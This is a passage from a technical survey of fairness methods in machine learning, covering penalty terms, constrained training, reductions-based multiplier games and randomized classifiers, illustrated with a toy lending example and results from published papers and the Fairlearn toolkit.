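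*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) adapts the penalty to recommender systems. For pairs of items where the user clicked one, it penalizes correlation between the difference in the items' scores and the group of the clicked item. Neither paper proves that a small correlation makes the system fair, and both justify the penalty by its practical results and ease of use.

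### Comparing whole distributions of scores

With two groups, zero correlation between group membership and a yes-or-no decision means equal approval rates. Zero correlation between group membership and a score means only equal average scores, so one group can still have many more members above the threshold.

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, addressed this by comparing the groups' entire score distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's. Jiang and colleagues proved that for scores between 0 and 1 it equals the parity gap averaged over all possible thresholds τ:

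W₁ = ∫₀¹ |P(S > τ | woman) − P(S > τ | man)| dτ.

With several groups, the penalty is the sum of each group's distance from a compromise distribution called the barycenter, which all groups can reach with the fewest expected changes to decisions. One version uses the sensitive attribute only to compute the penalty, so the finished model does not need it.

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, compares people in pairs:

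HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k̃(sᵢ, sⱼ) l̃(aᵢ, aⱼ).

Here k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are, and l does the same for attributes. The tildes indicate centering, which subtracts the average similarities. HSIC is large when people with similar attributes tend to get similar scores. For two groups, such as women and men, HSIC equals a constant times the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is the average similarity among women's scores, plus that among men's, minus twice the average similarity between women's and men's scores. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−(s − s′)²/2σ²), it is zero only when the two groups' score distributions are identical.

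Two invented cases show what each penalty can miss. In both, the lender approves scores above 0.5. In the "spread" case, all ten women score 0.45, while five men score 0.05 and five score 0.85. In the "squeezed" case, all women score 0.49 and all men score 0.51.

| | Spread | Squeezed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap in decisions | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Absolute correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual information, from average scores | 0 | 0.0002 |
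| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Squared MMD (Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.4) | 0.35 | 0.0025 |

Correlation doesn't detect a difference in the spread of scores between groups with equal averages. Mutual information also fails to detect it if the program treats scores as probabilities of approval and averages them within each group, a common way to make the measure smooth. This averaging is correct for a lender who approves applicants at random with those probabilities, but not for one who applies a threshold.

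The penalties that do well in the other case fail in the squeezed case. Every man gets a loan and no woman does, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.02 because the gap exists only for thresholds between 0.49 and 0.51. A model can lower this penalty by moving all its scores closer together without changing any decision. Correlation avoids this weakness because it divides by the spread of the scores. The kernel penalty can in principle detect any difference, but it is only weakly sensitive to differences much smaller than σ, which the developer has to choose. A developer should therefore check the parity gap at the actual threshold, whichever penalty the model was trained with.

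### Penalties on pairs of people

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, proposed penalties for both groups and individuals. They pair every member of one group with every member of the other, n₁n₂ pairs in all, and give each pair a weight w that is larger the closer the two people's true outcomes are. The individual and group penalties are

R_individual = (1/n₁n₂) Σ w(yᵢ, yⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)²

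R_group = [(1/n₁n₂) Σ w(yᵢ, yⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)]².

The individual and group penalties differ only in whether the differences in scores are squared before or after they are summed. In the lending example, let w be 1 for two people with the same outcome and 0 otherwise, and use decisions as scores. Of the 100 pairs of a woman and a man, 54 have the same outcome, and the model gives the two people different decisions in 26 of these, so the individual penalty is 0.26. The man gets the loan in 21 of the 26 pairs and the woman in 5. The group penalty lets these differences cancel, giving (−0.16)², or about 0.026. A hybrid version sums the pairs separately for each outcome, so differences cancel only within an outcome. For decisions, it equals the squared gap in true positive rates plus the squared gap in false positive rates, so it penalizes violations of equalized odds.

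The individual penalty treats two people as similar when their recorded outcomes are similar. It therefore does not need the distance between applicants that the similarity rule of Dwork and colleagues requires, but it inherits any bias in the recorded outcomes. It also does not penalize unequal treatment within a group. The 2021 table lists this work only under disparate treatment, although one of its penalties is a group measure.

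Berk and colleagues varied η on six datasets and plotted error against unfairness. On the Compas data and on data about Taiwanese credit card users, they could reduce individual unfairness up to a point with almost no increase in error, after which the error rose sharply. On the other four datasets, error rose at a roughly steady rate as unfairness fell. Training a separate model for each group barely improved the trade-off and sometimes worsened it, partly because the separate models overfitted. They concluded that the loss of accuracy from reducing unfairness has to be measured for each application.

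They also pointed out that a model that gives everyone the same score minimizes all their penalties. As the penalty weight η grew, their models approached the best constant model on every dataset. Mutual information, Wasserstein distance and HSIC are also zero for a constant model, as is the parity gap of a lender who rejects everyone.

Jiang and colleagues reported the best fairness on all four of their datasets. On the German credit, bank marketing and community crime data, their penalty nearly eliminated the gaps at a threshold of 0.5, but the error rates of 0.306, 0.114 and 0.313 were about the same as those from predicting the larger class for everyone, since the smaller class makes up about 30%, 11% and 30% of the cases. They had picked the settings with the lowest disparity, and some of the settings they tried gave the task loss no weight. On the Adult data, the penalized model was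 still useful. Its error rose from 0.142 to 0.199, while the summed gaps for four groups by race and sex fell from 0.413 to 0.014. But their post-processing method reached a gap of 0.013 with an error of 0.174.

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Researchers who propose a penalty usually choose the datasets, data preparation and competing methods used to test it. Han and colleagues found published accuracies on the Adult dataset that differed by 0.17 between papers. Their Fair Fairness Benchmark of 2023 applies the same data preparation and kinds of neural network to every method. The methods are a penalty on the difference in average scores, the prejudice remover, HSIC and two adversarial methods. The benchmark covers 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets, most of them with two sensitive attributes, each treated as binary.

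HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness, although few earlier papers had compared against it. Its advantage was clearest on tables of personal data and weaker on images. *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (Chung, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) also found HSIC weak on images. The task was to predict whether annotators had called a celebrity's face attractive, with sex as the sensitive attribute. An HSIC method reduced the equalized-odds gap from 23.7 to 19.4, while the paper's own penalty, which computes MMD separately for each true outcome, reduced it to 2.5. Accuracy was 82.6% without a fairness method, 81.7% with HSIC and 80.8% with the paper's penalty. Part of the difference in the gap may arise because the paper's penalty targets equalized odds directly.

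For most methods, Han and colleagues could control the trade-off by changing the weight, with larger weights giving smaller gaps. The exception was adversarial debiasing, whose results showed no consistent pattern. This control is a practical argument for explicit penalties, but on a set of online comments, changing the weights did not affect the parity gap.

Han and colleagues also trained ordinary models ten times on each dataset, with different splits of the data, to see whether there was a stable bias to correct. On Adult, the parity gap between men and women was 16.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On the German credit data it was 7.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a lucky split alone could make a method appear to halve the gap. They advised against evaluating fairness methods on the German credit, bank marketing and KDD Census data, and on three of five newer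 census tasks. Jiang and colleagues used four datasets, including two of these.

The benchmark includes no methods with hard constraints, so it cannot show how penalties compare with them. It also leaves out the Wasserstein, correlation and pairwise penalties.

### Several attributes at once

In the gerrymandering example, where a classifier approves only Black men and white women, separate penalties for race and sex would both be zero. The mutual information between the decisions and the combination of race and sex is 0.69 nats, the highest possible for a yes-or-no decision. A penalty on the combination can therefore detect this kind of unfairness.

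Monnier, George and colleagues extended the prejudice remover in *MIFair*. Their penalty is the mutual information between a vector of sensitive attributes and a quantity that depends on the fairness goal. This quantity is the prediction for demographic parity, the prediction among truly positive cases for equal opportunity, and whether the prediction is correct for equal accuracy. The penalty also works with more than two possible predictions.

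One experiment on the Adult dataset combined race, sex and relationship status, each with two values, into eight subgroups. Bringing every pair of subgroups within 0.2 of each other required an η of about 0.16 for demographic parity and about 13 for equal opportunity. That tolerance is loose, since it would allow two subgroups to have approval rates of 40% and 60%. On a task with three hair colors, the strongest penalty reduced the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by at most 9.1%. Penalizing unequal accuracy widened the gaps in true positive rates, so a developer cannot assume that pursuing one fairness goal will also achieve another.

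Monnier and colleagues compared MIFair with another method only once, using 20 subgroups on Adult. The other method was an older penalty that estimates approval rates with kernels. They emphasized that MIFair was more accurate, but the two methods reached different levels of fairness, so the comparison does not establish that either is better. At its strongest reported setting, MIFair had an accuracy of 0.788 and a summed gap of 0.191. At a moderate setting, the kernel penalty had a summed gap of 0.021 and an accuracy of 0.760, which is hardly better than the roughly 0.75 achieved by predicting a low income for everyone.

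Mutual information in this form needs attributes with a few distinct values, so a developer would have to sort ages into bands. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) proposes penalties that accept categories and continuous values together, and that also work for predicting quantities such as insurance claims. The penalties use distance covariance, which is related to HSIC but based on distances instead of similarities. For each pair of people, the program computes how far apart their predictions are and how far apart their attributes are. It subtracts the average distances, multiplies the two results, and averages over all pairs. Distance covariance is zero only if predictions and attributes are independent, so it detects the differences in spread that correlation misses.

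One of their penalties, joint distance covariance, measures dependence among the prediction and all the attributes at once. It needs strong assumptions when the attributes depend on each other, as age and marital status do. Their alternative joins the attributes into one vector and applies ordinary distance covariance to it, which in their experience works about as well and sometimes better. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of people, whereas it grows with the cube for an earlier kernel method that handles the same range of attributes.

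Lee and colleagues illustrated the difference on the Compas data. When they penalized only the gap between white and all other defendants, predictions for those two groups moved closer together, but gaps remained between men and women and among the non-white groups. Penalizing sex and detailed ethnicity jointly brought average predictions closer together across sexes, ethnic groups and their combinations. To choose the weight η, they recommend plotting the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the groups' prediction distributions differ, at each weight. The plot at least lets developers see how much difference remains at a given weight, which they can't tell from the value of η alone.

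### Small groups in small batches

The loss is an average over people, so a random batch gives a reasonable estimate of it. A fairness penalty compares groups, so its estimate is unreliable when the batch contains few people from the smallest group. Han and colleagues used batches of 32 for the German credit data, where the smaller age group makes up about 19% of applicants, so a typical batch contains about six of its members. If a model approved 70% of both age groups overall, their approval rates within such a batch would still differ by about 0.17 on average, purely by chance. Computing the penalty from scores instead of decisions reduces this noise, because scores vary less, but does not eliminate it.

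When the true gap is small, the sign of the estimated gap changes from batch to batch, and the penalty often pushes scores in the wrong direction. Each member of the small group also has more weight (1/6 against 1/26 in this example), so a few unusual applicants can determine the step. The noise does not average out, because absolute gaps, mutual information and Wasserstein distances cannot be negative. Even a perfectly fair model has a positive penalty in most batches, and training can reduce it by making everyone's scores more similar. A high η with small batches can therefore make a model less useful without making it fairer.

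Equal opportunity makes the shortage of examples worse, because it compares only qualified people. Monnier and colleagues found that their penalty worked less well for this goal on the Adult dataset, particularly for non-white subgroups, because only about a quarter of the people in it have high incomes and so count as qualified. Combining attributes also leaves fewer examples in each group. In their celebrity images, women labeled "chubby" are outnumbered hundreds to one by other women, so a random batch of 128 images would usually contain none of them, and the penalty would then not reflect how the model treated them.

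Larger batches help, as does including enough people from every subgroup in each batch, which Monnier and colleagues consider necessary for reliable estimates. Neither can make up for a group that is small in the whole training set. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on how far the Wasserstein penalty on the training data can understate the true disparity, and the bound depends on the size of the smallest group. With two groups, the smaller one must contain about 28,000 people to guarantee with 95% confidence that the penalty understates the disparity by at most 0.1. This is a worst case, and far fewer people will often be enough, but the entire German credit dataset contains only 1,000.

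## Fairness as a limit the model must meet

A developer who trains with a penalty learns only afterwards how large the remaining gap is. The alternative is to state the acceptable gap first. Training then has to

minimize L(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ ε,

where L is the ordinary loss, U measures unfairness and ε is the limit. U can be the parity gap or the gap in true positive rates. A developer can also impose several measures at once, each with its own limit.

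Suppose the lender can choose among four models. The first is the lending model from the earlier sections. The others approve the same people plus one, two or three of the unqualified women whom the first model turned down.

| Model | Error rate | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second (one more woman) | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Third (two more) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Fourth (three more) | 0.45 | 0 |

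With a limit of 0.40 on the gap, the lender keeps the first model. The limit is inactive because removing it would change nothing. A limit of 0.20 is active. It excludes the first model, and the most accurate model left has a gap of exactly 0.20. With a limit of 0.05, only the fourth model remains. A limit is infeasible if no available model meets it. This rarely happens with demographic parity alone, since a model that rejects everyone has no gap, but it is more likely when there are several requirements. A lender who wants a gap of at most 0.05 and an error rate of at most 0.40 cannot use any of the four models.

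Real training searches over continuous settings instead of a short list. As with penalties, true decision rates make this search difficult, because a tiny change in θ almost never moves anyone across the threshold. The gradient, which measures how the rate responds to such changes, is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to determine how to change θ when the model breaks the limit.

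The allowed settings can also form separate regions. The gap is zero if the lender sets the approval threshold so low that everyone gets a loan or so high that nobody does, but it is 0.30 at the threshold in between. A program that has found one allowed region can't easily determine whether there is a better one beyond the forbidden settings.

### Limits on covariance

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, avoided both problems by limiting a surrogate. They used the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the signed distance from the decision boundary:

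−c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) d(xᵢ) ≤ c.

Here a is 1 for men and 0 for women, and ā is the average of a. The value d(x) is positive for applicants the model approves and negative for those it rejects, and its size grows with their distance from the boundary. With ten women and ten men, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between the two groups' average values of d(x). If the men average 0.8 and the women 0.2, the covariance is 0.15. A limit of c = 0.05 would allow the averages to differ by at most 0.2.

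For a linear model, d(x) is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, so the covariance is linear in the weights. The allowed weights therefore form a convex region, and standard software can find the best model in it. Training requires the sensitive attribute, but the finished model doesn't need it.

Zafar and colleagues judged the results by the ratio of the two groups' approval rates. Under an EEOC rule of thumb, this ratio should be at least 80%. The lending model's is 0.40/0.70, or 57%. On the Adult data and a bank's marketing call data, tighter covariance limits gave higher ratios, and a covariance of zero corresponded to a ratio of about 100% on the training data. At a given ratio, accuracy was about the same as with the prejudice remover, slightly better on Adult and slightly worse on the bank data, but the prejudice remover used the sensitive attribute to make its predictions.

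The constrained models equalized the rates differently on the two datasets. On Adult, they gave more women and fewer men a positive prediction. On the bank data, they only gave fewer positive predictions to the age groups that had received more of them, because this lowered accuracy less. Zafar and colleagues considered this a problem for a bank that wants to find customers, so they also reversed the problem, minimizing the covariance while limiting how much the loss may rise. This version can include a limit for each person, so that the new model still approves everyone in the favored group whom the original model approved. Adding these limits lowered accuracy further for the same ratio.

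In their 2016 paper, Zafar and colleagues changed the quantity in the covariance to constrain error rates. To compare false negative rates, for example, they replaced d(x) with a number that equals d(x) for qualified applicants whom the model rejects and zero for everyone else. The covariance then shows whether one group's wrongful rejections are more numerous or more severe. These constraints are no longer convex. Each is a difference of two convex functions, so the software uses convex-concave programming, which typically replaces the part that curves the wrong way with a straight-line approximation, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. This works well in practice but may miss the best model.

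They tested the method on 5,278 Black and white defendants in the Compas data, using half of them for training. Each gap below is an error rate for Black defendants minus the same rate for white defendants, when each method was set to equalize both error rates.

| | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Covariance constraints | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
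| Heavier weights on one group's mistakes | 0.660 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Post-processing of Hardt and colleagues | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The covariance constraints removed most of the unfairness and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Retraining with heavier weights, a much simpler method, did the same, but it was unreliable on artificial data, where its accuracy fell to 0.38 in one case. Zafar and colleagues attributed the remaining gap in false negative rates to the small training set, which makes the covariance hard to estimate.

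Their artificial data also include a case where constraining the gap in one error rate makes the gap in the other much wider. Without constraints, the gaps were 0.25 in false positive rates and 0.14 in false negative rates. Constraining only the false negative gap reduced it to 0.04 but raised the false positive gap to 0.55. Constraining both nearly closed both gaps but lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69.

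### When the surrogate is fair and the decisions are not

Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that they had observed the link between covariance and approval rates but had not proved it. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that the link can fail badly.

In the "spread" case from the discussion of penalties, all women score 0.45, half the men score 0.05 and the other half 0.85. The covariance is zero, so this model meets even the strictest covariance limit. With a threshold of 0.5, half the men and none of the women get loans. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the covariance, because the terms aᵢ − ā sum to zero. If the lender adds 0.1 to every score, half the men and all of the women get loans, so the gap in approval rates is still 0.50 but now favors women. A developer who limits only the covariance can't control which of these models training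 returns.

The second weakness is that a flexible model can satisfy the covariance limit by greatly changing a few people's scores. If ten men's scores average 0.5 higher than ten women's, for instance, raising one already approved woman's score by 5 equalizes the averages without changing any decisions. Simple models can rarely single out one person in this way. When Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult, tightening the limit had no effect on the parity gap unless they also forced the model to be simple.

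Other surrogates can be too strict for any model to satisfy. Yongkai Wu and colleagues proposed bounding the true gap between a convex and a concave function, which guarantees that any model satisfying the bounds stays within the limit. On the artificial data of Lohaus and colleagues, no model satisfied these bounds unless the permitted gap in each direction was above 1.13, even though a parity gap cannot exceed 1. The true limit was feasible, because a constant classifier meets it.

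*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) proposes replacing each decision with tanh(k·max(0, s)), where s is the person's score and k is a small constant. This value never exceeds 1, so one extreme score cannot offset many decisions. On similar artificial data, the tanh surrogate followed the true gap more closely than the linear and convex-concave surrogates did, but this was a single two-dimensional example and the result may not hold on other data.

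Lohaus and colleagues instead use the true gap to decide when to stop. Their method, SearchFair, trains a model with a surrogate term of weight λ and measures the true gap. If the model favors one group at λ = 0 and the other at λ = 1, SearchFair tries the midpoint and keeps halving the interval. They proved that under mild conditions the gap changes continuously with λ, so it is zero for some λ between 0 and 1.

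In tests on six datasets, SearchFair consistently got close to a zero gap. The covariance constraint and a similar linear one did reasonably well on Adult and Dutch census data with linear classifiers, but failed on both with flexible ones. On images of celebrities, they helped little with either kind of classifier. The researchers chose the models' settings for accuracy alone and relied on the constraint for fairness. When they also considered fairness in choosing the settings, the linear constraints tended to do better.

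SearchFair sometimes lost considerable accuracy in becoming fair. On Adult, it and every other method that reached demographic parity produced nearly constant classifiers, which predict a low income for almost everyone. This loss was avoidable, since the post-processing method of Jiang and colleagues nearly eliminated the gaps between groups on Adult and remained much more accurate than a constant prediction.

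### A game between a learner and a multiplier

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, kept the true decision rates and avoided gradients of them altogether. Their method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems with weighted examples. It attaches a multiplier λ to the limit. For the lender with a limit of 0.05, the combined objective is

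error rate + λ × (gap − 0.05).

Two players take turns. The learner picks the model that minimizes this objective for the current λ. The second player then raises λ if the model exceeds the limit, or lowers λ, though never below zero, if the model is under the limit.

The learner's task is simple because the gap is a sum over people, so each mistake can be given its own weight. One mistake among the twenty applicants adds 0.05 to the error rate. Approving a woman lowers the gap by 0.10, and approving a man raises it by 0.10. At λ = 0.3, a change of 0.10 in the gap counts as 0.03, so wrongly rejecting a woman has a weight of 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 and wrongly approving one has a weight of 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. For men, the two weights are swapped. Many standard training programs accept such weights, so the method works with decision trees or neural networks as well as linear models, and the program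 needs no information about fairness.

Suppose λ starts at zero. The learner picks the first of the four models, with a gap of 0.30. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier rises by

0.5 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.125.

This is not yet enough to change the learner's choice. Approving another unqualified woman adds 0.05 to the error rate and reduces the penalty by 0.10λ, so it is worthwhile only if λ exceeds 0.5. After four rounds λ is exactly 0.5 and all four models tie. If the learner keeps the most accurate one, λ rises to 0.625 and the learner switches to the fourth model. That model's gap of zero is 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.025 a round. After five rounds λ is back at 0.5, and the cycle repeats.

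The two players never settle on a single model. In every cycle, the learner picks the first model once and the fourth model five times. The average gap over a cycle is 0.30/6 = 0.05, exactly the limit, and the average error rate is 0.425. The method therefore returns a mixture of the models from all rounds and draws one at random for each decision. If no model can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising, which shows that the limit is infeasible.

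Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, use this additive rule in one of their algorithms. The rule of Agarwal and colleagues differs slightly. They add the step to a running total uₖ for each constraint k and then compute

λₖ = B exp(uₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)),

which keeps the sum of the multipliers below a cap B. They also compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. In the lending example the overall approval rate is 0.55, so the violation is 0.15 instead of 0.30. A developer who sets the limit to 0.05 in their method allows a gap of 0.10 between two groups of equal size.

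Agarwal and colleagues proved that if the learner always finds its best model, the mixture comes close to the lowest possible error among all mixtures that meet the limits. The proof gives only a loose bound on how long this takes. With two groups and an accuracy setting of 0.01, the bound allows roughly 2.6 billion rounds to guarantee that the mixture exceeds the limit on the training data by at most about 0.01. The program can stop much earlier because it measures after each round how far it still is from the solution.

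The experiments compared the method with post-processing and two ways of changing the training data, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees on the Adult, COMPAS, law school and Dutch census datasets. On test data, the method matched or beat the others at nearly every level of fairness, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting the training data often left a substantial gap between groups. Post-processing removed the gap but sometimes had a higher error rate. Most methods lost little accuracy, except on the Dutch data. All models received the sensitive attribute as an input, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy the method loses when the attribute is unavailable at decision time.

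The approach covers demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal accuracy, but not equal positive predictive value. That measure is an average over the approved applicants, and who is approved depends on the model, so it can't be written as a sum of separate terms for each person. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) presents an algorithm that also handles such measures.

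Enforcing a limit on error rates also requires data on outcomes, but a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approves. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) proposed approving everyone at first. This satisfies the limit, since every group then has the same false positive rate, and the resulting data are unbiased. The procedure then uses the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues to find fair models. A longer initial phase causes more mistakes but allows a tighter limit. Ignoring constants, a lender with 10,000 applicants could make about 100 additional mistakes and overshoot the limit by 0.1, or make about 1,000 and overshoot it by 0.03.

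### Decisions by lottery

Randomization makes the limit cheaper to meet. Suppose the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant to decide between the third model, with a gap of 0.10, and the fourth, with a gap of 0. The expected gap is

½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05,

which meets the limit, and the expected error rate is 0.425. The only single model that meets the limit is the fourth, with an error rate of 0.45.

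Both models give the same answer for nineteen of the twenty applicants. The coin toss decides whether the remaining one, an unqualified woman, gets a loan. The mixture from the multiplier game has the same expected gap and error rate, but it leaves three women's results to chance, each with a probability of 5/6. A limit on group rates does not distinguish between the two mixtures.

A rejected applicant could apply again with identical data and get a loan. The lender would also have trouble giving her a reason for the rejection, since the same application might have succeeded. Dwork and colleagues also allowed random decisions, but they required similar people to have similar chances, which the reductions approach does not require.

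Bechavod and colleagues give an extreme example with two lending models, one that approves every woman and no man, and another that approves every man and no woman. If the lender chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, every applicant has a 50% chance of approval, so the expected false positive and false negative rates are exactly equal across groups. These expected rates are the same whether the lender tosses the coin for each applicant or only once for the whole year, but with a single toss it rejects every applicant of one sex that year.

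The limit also holds only on average over the draws. Half of the time, the half-and-half mixture produces an actual gap of 0.10, twice the limit, among the twenty applicants. If there are thousands of applicants and a separate draw for each, the actual gap will usually be close to the expected one.

Bechavod and colleagues show that a mixture never needs more than two models to meet one fairness constraint. Cotter and colleagues prove that m constraints require at most m + 1 models, and they find the smaller mixture by solving a linear program over the models already produced in training. A smaller mixture is easier to store and inspect, but some of its decisions are still random.

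Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version without randomization. It trains one model for each multiplier value in a grid, and the developer chooses one of them. With two groups, the grid for demographic parity has one dimension. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they considered too many to search. The chosen model may also be less accurate than the mixture or slightly exceed the limit.

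### Several classes and several limits

The original reduction handles yes-or-no decisions. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extended it to decisions with more than two outcomes. A lender might offer a full loan, a smaller loan or none. Their version of demographic parity requires

P(h(X) = k | A = a) = P(h(X) = k)

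for every group a and every outcome k. Their version of equalized odds requires the same among people with each true outcome. The developer does not have to name one outcome as the favorable one, which helps in tasks where no outcome is clearly best.

The number of constraints grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Each equation becomes two inequalities, one in each direction. For two groups and two outcomes, the original method needs 4 constraints for demographic parity and 8 for equalized odds. With three outcomes, the numbers rise to 12 and 36.

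The extension can also enforce several fairness definitions at once, but the definitions may conflict. In the lending example, a model that satisfies equalized odds exactly has a parity gap of 0.1(t − f), where t and f are its true and false positive rates. Requiring a gap of zero as well would make the model useless. A limit of 0.05 allows t − f to be as high as 0.5, and a limit of 0.10 excludes none of these models. Combining definitions is therefore practical when the limits are loose enough to allow for the difference in base rates.

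Boubekraoui and colleagues compared their method with six others on seven multiclass datasets and three binary ones. They report that it outperformed the others and improved fairness by up to 92% without compromising prediction quality. The 92% is the best result among many combinations of dataset and measure, so the typical improvement is probably smaller.

### True rates for the multipliers, a surrogate for the model

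The reductions approach assumes that the learner can find the best model in every round. Neural networks learn by gradient steps, which do not guarantee this. Gradient steps also need a smooth objective. If a developer replaces the true rates with a smooth surrogate throughout, the finished model satisfies the limit on the surrogate instead of the limit on the true rates.

Cotter and colleagues noticed that only one of the two players needs gradients of the rates. The player that adjusts the model needs them to determine how the constraint responds to small changes in θ, but the player that adjusts the multiplier needs only the size of any violation, which can be found by counting the current model's decisions. Their method, the proxy-Lagrangian, therefore uses a smooth surrogate to update the model and the true rates to update the multipliers. If the model already meets the true limit, the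 constraint's weight falls even if the surrogate still indicates a violation.

They tested this on the Adult dataset with linear models. The constraints required the true positive rate for each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives the test results for the two groups whose rates were below this limit without constraints. Each constrained model is a mixture of three linear models.

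| | Error rate | Women's rate, relative to everyone's | Black people's rate, relative to everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for model and multipliers | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate for model, true rates for multipliers | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When the surrogate determined the multipliers as well, the model overshot the requirement. The surrogate was a hinge function, which counts a person whom the model approves by a narrow margin as partly rejected. Training therefore had to raise the two groups' true rates well above the requirement before the surrogate rates met it, and this reduced accuracy. When the true rates determined the multipliers, the error rate was the same as without any constraint. This model only just met the limits on the training data, so it missed them on the test data, though by less than one percentage point.

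The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this result. The proof compares the model's error with that of the best model that meets the surrogate limit, so it guarantees no better accuracy than using the surrogate throughout. It also assumes that the loss and the surrogate are convex, which is not the case for neural networks. In experiments, however, Lohaus and colleagues found that the method was the only one in their comparison to match SearchFair in fairness, with both simple and flexible classifiers.

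### What developers can run

Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit that grew out of the code of Agarwal and colleagues, implements the reductions approach. According to its documentation page *Mitigations*, both the randomized version and the grid search support demographic parity, equalized odds, and equal true positive, false positive or overall error rates. They also support bounded group loss, which limits the average loss in every group, and can be used to predict quantities as well as classes. The toolkit also includes a post-processing method, adversarial training, and a tool that removes correlations with the sensitive attribute from the data.

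Researchers have released code for the other methods. Zafar and colleagues published Python code for the covariance constraints, and Boubekraoui and colleagues did the same for their extension to several classes. Lohaus and colleagues released SearchFair. The code of Cotter and colleagues was part of an old version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library.

The Fairlearn documentation warns that a mathematical guarantee on a fairness measure does not mean that the results are fair. It also notes that a randomized model can give different outputs for identical data. Fairlearn lets developers see the probabilities behind each decision, but using them to remove the randomness, for example by approving everyone whose chance of approval is above one half, can break the limit. With a limit of 0.20, the lender could use the first model two-thirds of the time and the fourth model one-third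 of the time, for an expected gap of exactly 0.20. The three additional women would each have a one-in-three chance of a loan. Rounding that chance down to zero leaves the lender with the first model and its gap of 0.30.

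## When penalties and limits give different models

A penalty and a limit can lead to exactly the same model. Suppose the lender's loss depends only on the parity gap g and equals (g − 0.30)², so training without a fairness term ends at a gap of 0.30. A limit of 0.05 moves the result to 0.05. A penalty ηg moves it to the point where the slope of the combined objective is zero:

2(g − 0.30) + η = 0, so g = 0.30 − η/2.

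With η = 0.5, the penalty also gives 0.05. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state the general rule in *Position*. If the loss and the unfairness measure are both convex, then under mild conditions the best model within the limit also minimizes a penalized loss, with the penalty weight equal to the limit's Lagrange multiplier at the solution.

That weight depends on the data. The table shows what happens if the lender retrains on new applicants, for whom the gap without a fairness term may differ.

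| Gap without a fairness term | Gap with η = 0.5 | Added loss | Gap with a limit of 0.05 | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.1225 |

If the gap has grown to 0.40, the old weight leaves a gap of 0.15. The limit still gives 0.05, but the model loses about twice as much accuracy as before. If the gap has shrunk to 0.20, the old weight removes it completely, which sacrifices more accuracy than the lender wanted. A fixed weight sets only the rate at which accuracy is traded for a smaller gap, so the remaining gap varies with the data. Under a limit, the gap is fixed and the loss of accuracy varies instead.

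### Where no weight works

Without convexity, there may be no penalty weight that gives the same model as a limit. Among the lender's four models, a limit of 0.20 selects the second, but no penalty weight selects only that model. A weight below 0.5 selects the first model, and a weight above 0.5 selects the fourth.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a continuous setting x between 0 and π/2:

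minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε.

Here cos x is the loss and sin x is the unfairness. With ε = 0.6, the best allowed setting is x = arcsin 0.6, where the loss is 0.8. The penalized objective, cos x + c sin x, is concave, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore leads to x = π/2, where the unfairness is 1, the same result as with no limit. If the weight is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which removes all unfairness but gives the highest possible loss. Setting c to the multiplier, 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, doesn't help, because the desired setting then has the highest penalized loss in the whole range, 1.25.

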